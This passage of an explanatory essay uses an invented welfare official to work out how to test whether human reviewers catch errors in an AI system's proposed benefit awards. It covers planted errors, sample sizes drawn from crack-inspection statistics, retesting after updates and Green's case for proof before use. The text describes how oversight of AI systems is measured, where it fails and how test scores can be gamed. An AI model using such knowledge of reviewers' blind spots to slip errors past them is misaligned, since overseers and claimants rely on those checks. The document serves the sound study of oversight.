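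Take Marta, the invented welfare official. She reviews 1,000 proposed awards a month, has about two minutes for each, and 50 of them are wrong. Her office wants to know whether she catches more than 90% of the errors. (In the earlier examples she catches 60%, but the office doesn't know that.)

### Building the test

The office should start by listing the failures that Marta answers for and what would expose each of them.

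| Failure | What would expose it | Include it in Marta's test? |
|---|---|---|
| The system misreads a figure on a payslip | The payslip in the file | Yes |
| The system overlooks a letter about rent | The letter in the file | Yes |
| Declared income conflicts with tax records | Both records | Yes, if she can open both |
| The claimant's partner has left and nobody reported it | A phone call or visit | Only if her job includes making one |
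| Awards to part-time workers drift downwards | Statistics on many awards | No, her team leader watches for this |

Conflicting income records are the EDPS's own example of a case that a welfare system should pass to a person.

The list may include errors that no official could catch. If nothing in the file shows that a partner has left, Marta can't catch the error however carefully she reads, and it would be unfair to test her on it. The office can check for this by giving each test file to two experienced colleagues with no time limit. If neither finds the error, the office should leave it out of the test and look for another safeguard.

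The errors in the test should be real mistakes the system has made, but the easiest sources, appeals and the log of past overrides, give a skewed sample. Claimants appeal when an award is too low and rarely when it is too high. The log contains only errors that officials have already caught, so a test built from it would be too easy. Recalculating a random sample of old awards by hand is slower, but it also finds the errors that everyone missed.

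If there are too few real errors to test with, the office can make its own. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing judgment about AI output in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified version, and then introducing one known change. Because the file then has only one error, the tester knows exactly what Marta missed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that the cases should be new to the person being tested and that someone independent should determine the right answers.

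The office then mixes the wrong awards with correct ones. Because people miss more errors when errors are rare, it should keep the usual error rate of 5%, which means 29 wrong awards in a total of 580. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 19 hours, so the test has to run over several days. Marta should have her normal screen, phone, workload and interruptions. An engineering handbook on aircraft damage, hosted on the AFGROW website, similarly recommends testing crack inspectors in conditions as close to the real job as is practical.

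According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, even experienced, certified inspectors rarely achieve a pass rate above 50% on their first attempt at a test that simulates their field work.

Marta's score should separately count the wrong awards she rejects, the right awards she rejects, and the wrong awards she replaces with the correct amount. If the system proposes €600 when the correct amount is €540, and she changes it to €480, she has caught the error but the claimant still gets the wrong amount. If her office sends every rejected award to a specialist, she only needs to catch the error, not correct it.

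The 551 correct awards would measure her false-alarm rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Her sensitivity, d′, is harder to measure. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones give a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.6, so the true value could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.1. With 400 correct cases the standard error falls to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and a small sample contains too few to estimate their rate reliably.

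### The same official without the AI

The office should also give Marta a matched set of files without the system's proposals and ask her to work out the awards herself. If she gets 27 of 29 difficult files right on her own but catches only 17 of 29 errors when the system proposes the award, the proposals are probably misleading her. If she gets only 17 right on her own, she more likely needs training or better files. But working out an award takes her ten minutes and reviewing one takes two, so she may miss errors for lack of time. To rule that out, the office would have to let her do some of the reviews without a time limit.

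Repeating this part every year would show whether she is losing the skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

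### Retesting after an update

After a system update, the office can run files with known answers through the new version to find its errors, then use those errors in the next test.

Repeating the full test after each update would take too long, but a short one can detect a large drop in Marta's catch rate. Suppose the office plants ten of the new errors and investigates if she misses more than one. She will miss more than one about 95% of the time if her catch rate has fallen to 60%, but only about 9% of the time if it is still 95%. The office can use this short test to decide when to repeat the full one, though ten errors are too few to show that she still catches more than 90%.

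### How many errors are enough?

The figure of 29 comes from engineers who test whether inspectors can find cracks in aircraft and spacecraft. If an inspector finds exactly 90% of cracks of a certain size, the chance of finding 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A perfect score therefore gives just over 95% confidence that the inspector's true rate is higher than 90%. With 28 cracks the chance is 5.2%, so a perfect score gives just under 95% confidence.

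NASA uses this method to qualify individual inspectors for some critical parts (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023, *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*). The tester includes unflawed pieces, and the inspector must find all 29 flaws. AFGROW's *POD Analysis* also gives the sizes of longer tests that allow some misses. The table also shows the chance that people of different ability would pass each test.

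| Errors in the test | Misses allowed | Passes if true catch rate is 90% | Passes if it is 95% | Passes if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 5% | 59% | over 99% |

All four tests are equally good at keeping out someone who catches only 90% of errors. But even a good overseer who catches 97.6% would fail the shortest test about half the time, so an office that can test with 61 errors should do so.

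Retakes weaken the result because someone who catches exactly 90% of errors has a 21% chance of passing the 29-error test at least once in five attempts. AFGROW's handbook says that a candidate who misses one of the 29 must be tested on at least 17 more, for a total of 46. Even this second chance raises that person's probability of passing from 4.7% to about 7%.

The office could avoid planting errors by waiting for real ones. If 5% of awards were wrong, the office would need about 580 awards to collect 29 errors. If the provider improved the system so that only 2% were wrong, the office would need about 1,450. Someone would also have to recalculate all 1,450 to find the errors, which would take about 240 hours at ten minutes each.

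Each type of failure needs its own test of 29 errors. Marta answers for at least three types: misread payslips, overlooked letters and conflicting income. To see 87 errors, she would have to review 1,740 proposals at a 5% failure rate, which is nearly two months of her work, or 4,350 proposals at a 2% rate, which is more than four months. Even if she catches 99% of each type, she has only a 42% chance of catching every error in all three tests. Allowing two misses in 61 errors per type raises that chance to 93%, but requires 183 errors, or 3,660 proposals at the 5% rate.

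Combining the types of error in one test saves time but can hide a weakness in one type. Suppose a test has 55 misread payslips and six conflicting incomes, and Marta catches all the payslips but only four of the conflicting incomes. She passes because she has missed only two of 61 errors, although she may miss a third of all conflicting incomes. Combining types is legitimate if the errors are a random sample of those the office meets, but the result then describes only her overall catch rate.

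NASA made a similar mistake. In the early 1970s, a study tested inspectors on 420 cracks and grouped small cracks with much larger ones. One group ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. NASA used results from this study to set the crack sizes that most trained inspectors should be able to find, so that it didn't have to test each inspector. Five decades later, Parker and colleagues found that most of the official sizes did not meet the intended standard of a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. They also found no record of why engineers had chosen that standard. A welfare office has no particular reason to copy it, and could set its pass mark according to how much harm each type of error does.

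NASA has published guidance on testing an inspector with fewer than 29 flaws, but it relies on a threshold for an instrument's signal, and Marta's decision to approve or reject produces no such signal.

This arithmetic also limits what most experiments on oversight can show about one person. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, each physician received wrong advice on two cases. In the Pakistani trial, each physician in the group with planted errors had three. Someone who catches all three has shown, with 95% confidence, only a catch rate above 37%, and a person who catches half of all errors would catch all three one time in eight. The X-ray experiment still had 530 decisions on wrong advice from its 265 physicians, which is plenty for estimating an average catch rate. Dhanorkar raises a separate problem, that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks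 and proxy measures.

### Do planted errors measure the right thing?

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In NASA's study of crack inspection, chemical etching of the metal left many of the planted cracks visible to the naked eye. The study also included no unflawed pieces, so it couldn't measure how often inspectors reported cracks that weren't there.

Using the system's own past mistakes removes much of this problem. Similarly, EPRI reports that some test pieces for inspectors come from equipment that was in service. The office can also compare Marta's results on planted and real errors. If it recalculates 100 random awards a month, it will find about 60 real errors a year. If she catches 95% of the planted errors but only 35 of those 60, the planted errors are too easy.

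People may also try harder in a test than at work. *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests measuring this by comparing how people do under neutral instructions with how they do when explicitly asked to look for errors. If Marta catches 95% of errors when she knows a batch contains some and 60% when she hasn't been told, she has the skill but doesn't always apply it in her normal work. Failing an announced test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one, because someone who misses many errors while trying hard is unlikely to do better on an ordinary day.

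A more serious limitation is that testers can't plant a failure they haven't imagined. They can partly address this by leaving a type of error out of Marta's training and seeing whether she catches it anyway. This would give some idea of how she handles unfamiliar errors, but the testers still have to think of the errors themselves.

Random recalculation can at least put an upper limit on how common unlisted failures are. If the office recalculates 1,200 awards in a year and finds no errors of an unlisted type, it can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about one award in 400. An office that makes 12,000 awards a year could still have up to 30 of these errors, and one of them could be disastrous for a family.

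The gap is much larger for AI agents, because nobody can list all the ways they might fail. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing an agent's behaviour thoroughly over many steps would cost more than most deployers can afford. A certificate for someone who oversees an agent should therefore name the failures the test covered.

Scores can also become targets, as volume did in the Robodebt scheme. If the office paid a bonus for catching planted errors, Marta might reject anything slightly odd, her colleagues might warn one another about the planted files, and her manager might choose easy errors to make the team look good. The office can reduce these risks by limiting false alarms, using each planted error only once and having someone outside the team choose the errors. It should also keep the scores out of pay decisions. These measures won't help much if Marta still has to clear 1,000 awards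 a month and can't check them properly at that speed.

### Should errors appear in live work?

Planting errors among real cases would solve the problem of people trying harder when they know they are being tested. AESIA's guidance rules this out as too dangerous, while the EDPS's guidance accepts it if it harms neither operators' performance nor individuals.

AESIA's caution makes sense for its own example of an insulin pump, because nobody can take back an injected dose. A benefit award is different because the office can stop a payment. The office could invent claimants based on closed files, put their cases in Marta's queue and have the payment system cancel their awards whatever she decides. The test would not cause a wrong award to any real claimant, so the office could satisfy the EDPS's condition about individuals and avoid most of the danger that worries AESIA.

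The performance condition is harder to meet. Ten planted errors a month would raise the share of wrong awards in Marta's queue only from 5% to about 6%. Reviewing them would take 20 minutes, and recalculating the ones she caught could take another 100. Together, these tasks could take up to 6% of her monthly review time away from real claimants. She might also become suspicious of correct awards. The office could check for this by comparing her false-alarm rate in months with and without planted errors.

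A sensible compromise would be to test Marta away from live work before she starts, then plant a few errors in her live work each month. At ten a month, it would take three months to collect 29 errors of one type and about nine months to cover all three types, as long as no update changed the system in the meantime.

### Green's case for proof before use

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies fail in two ways. People can't reliably do what the policies require, and having a person involved makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. He would therefore assume that human oversight doesn't work and require government agencies to show that it does before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

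Under Green's proposal, an agency must first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, he considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

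If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must test the combination. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople to find problems and test remedies, followed by laboratory experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if the experiments suggest that decisions will improve and that people can do the oversight expected of them, and it would keep monitoring afterwards. It would also have to publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models the approval requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

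Green asks whether an oversight arrangement works, while Marta's test checks whether one official can do her part in it. Green's question requires much less testing of each official. An experiment that gives 100 officials three errors each can't certify any of them, but it can show whether officials in general catch 30% of errors or 80%.

The main objection to demanding proof is that it could remove a safeguard that helps. Sterz and colleagues read the same research more favourably, calling its results mixed. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often made good decisions when their tool showed wrong scores, although nobody had proved beforehand that they could do so.

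Green anticipates part of this objection. He says that letting algorithms run without human oversight is "certainly not" the answer. If an agency can't prove that oversight works, it should not adopt the algorithm, and people should keep making the decisions. This works for a system the agency has not yet adopted, but it is less clear what should happen when the system is already in use, because an agency that finds its reviewers inadequate might keep the algorithm and drop the reviewers.

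Marta shows why that could be a mistake. With a catch rate of 60%, she would almost certainly fail a test with a 90% pass mark. But under the costs assumed earlier, she prevents ten times as much harm as she causes, so removing her would leave claimants worse off. The office should keep her but stop relying on her approval alone to make the system safe. It should also add a second reviewer or restrict what the system may propose.

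Another objection is that testing overseers can be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect and correct errors. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. Experiments need specialist staff, their results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer, Lazar and Baum worry about the burden on small businesses and suggest using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer.

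That seems too lenient for a system that decides whether families can pay their rent, since a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. Instead of each small office running its own experiment, the provider could run one with officials from several offices that use the same version. Each office could then check its own staff with fewer planted errors. Green's burden of proof is reasonable for new high-stakes systems, but an office with an existing system should keep its reviewers working while it tests them.

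### Who bears the consequences?

AESIA's guide gives two answers about who is responsible. In one passage, final responsibility for the system's actions lies with the people in charge of it at the provider and the deployer. In another, on automation bias, it lies with the people who interact with the system, because they make the final decision. The second answer puts Marta in the position Gaube and colleagues warn about, being responsible for preventing harm without having the power to prevent it.

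Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition system produced an incorrect match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system.

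Test results can help an organisation assign responsibility more fairly. If experienced officials with unlimited time can't find an error in the file, the fault lies with whoever should have supplied the missing information. The provider is at fault if the system didn't show officials a document it had used, and the deployer is at fault if the office never collected the information. If officials find the error when they have ten minutes but miss it when they have two, the deployer has given them too little time. The provider should also answer for an update that introduces new errors without warning.

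Marta's own performance is the likely explanation only if she repeatedly misses an error that most of her colleagues catch under the same conditions. Even then, the office should first train her, and should blame her only if she was careless or ignored instructions. If the office never tested her, it should bear the consequences, because it relied on her review without finding out whether it worked.

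Making the deployer pay also gives it a reason to maintain its staff's skills. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that rely on an automated checker, whose occasional failures leave people to find errors alone. An organisation that bore all the harm from missed errors kept enough human skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker failed, while one that bore only 30% of the harm kept enough to catch 23%. But liability may not be enough. With the best checker in the simulation, even the organisation that bore all the harm let its staff's skills decline so far that they initially caught only 21.5% of errors when the checker failed. Where such a failure would be very harmful, regulators might need to set a minimum catch rate as well.

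If Marta fails on some kinds of award, she should stop approving those kinds alone. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work supervised shifts before returning to full duty if they have had too little recent practice. Marta could review awards alongside a colleague until she passes a test with new errors.

The office also has a responsibility to the people whose awards she has already approved. If she has missed 20 wrong awards a month for a year, 240 claimants have received the wrong amount. Her results for each type of error would show which awards to recheck first. If she catches misread payslips but misses conflicting incomes, the office can start with the awards where the two income records disagree.
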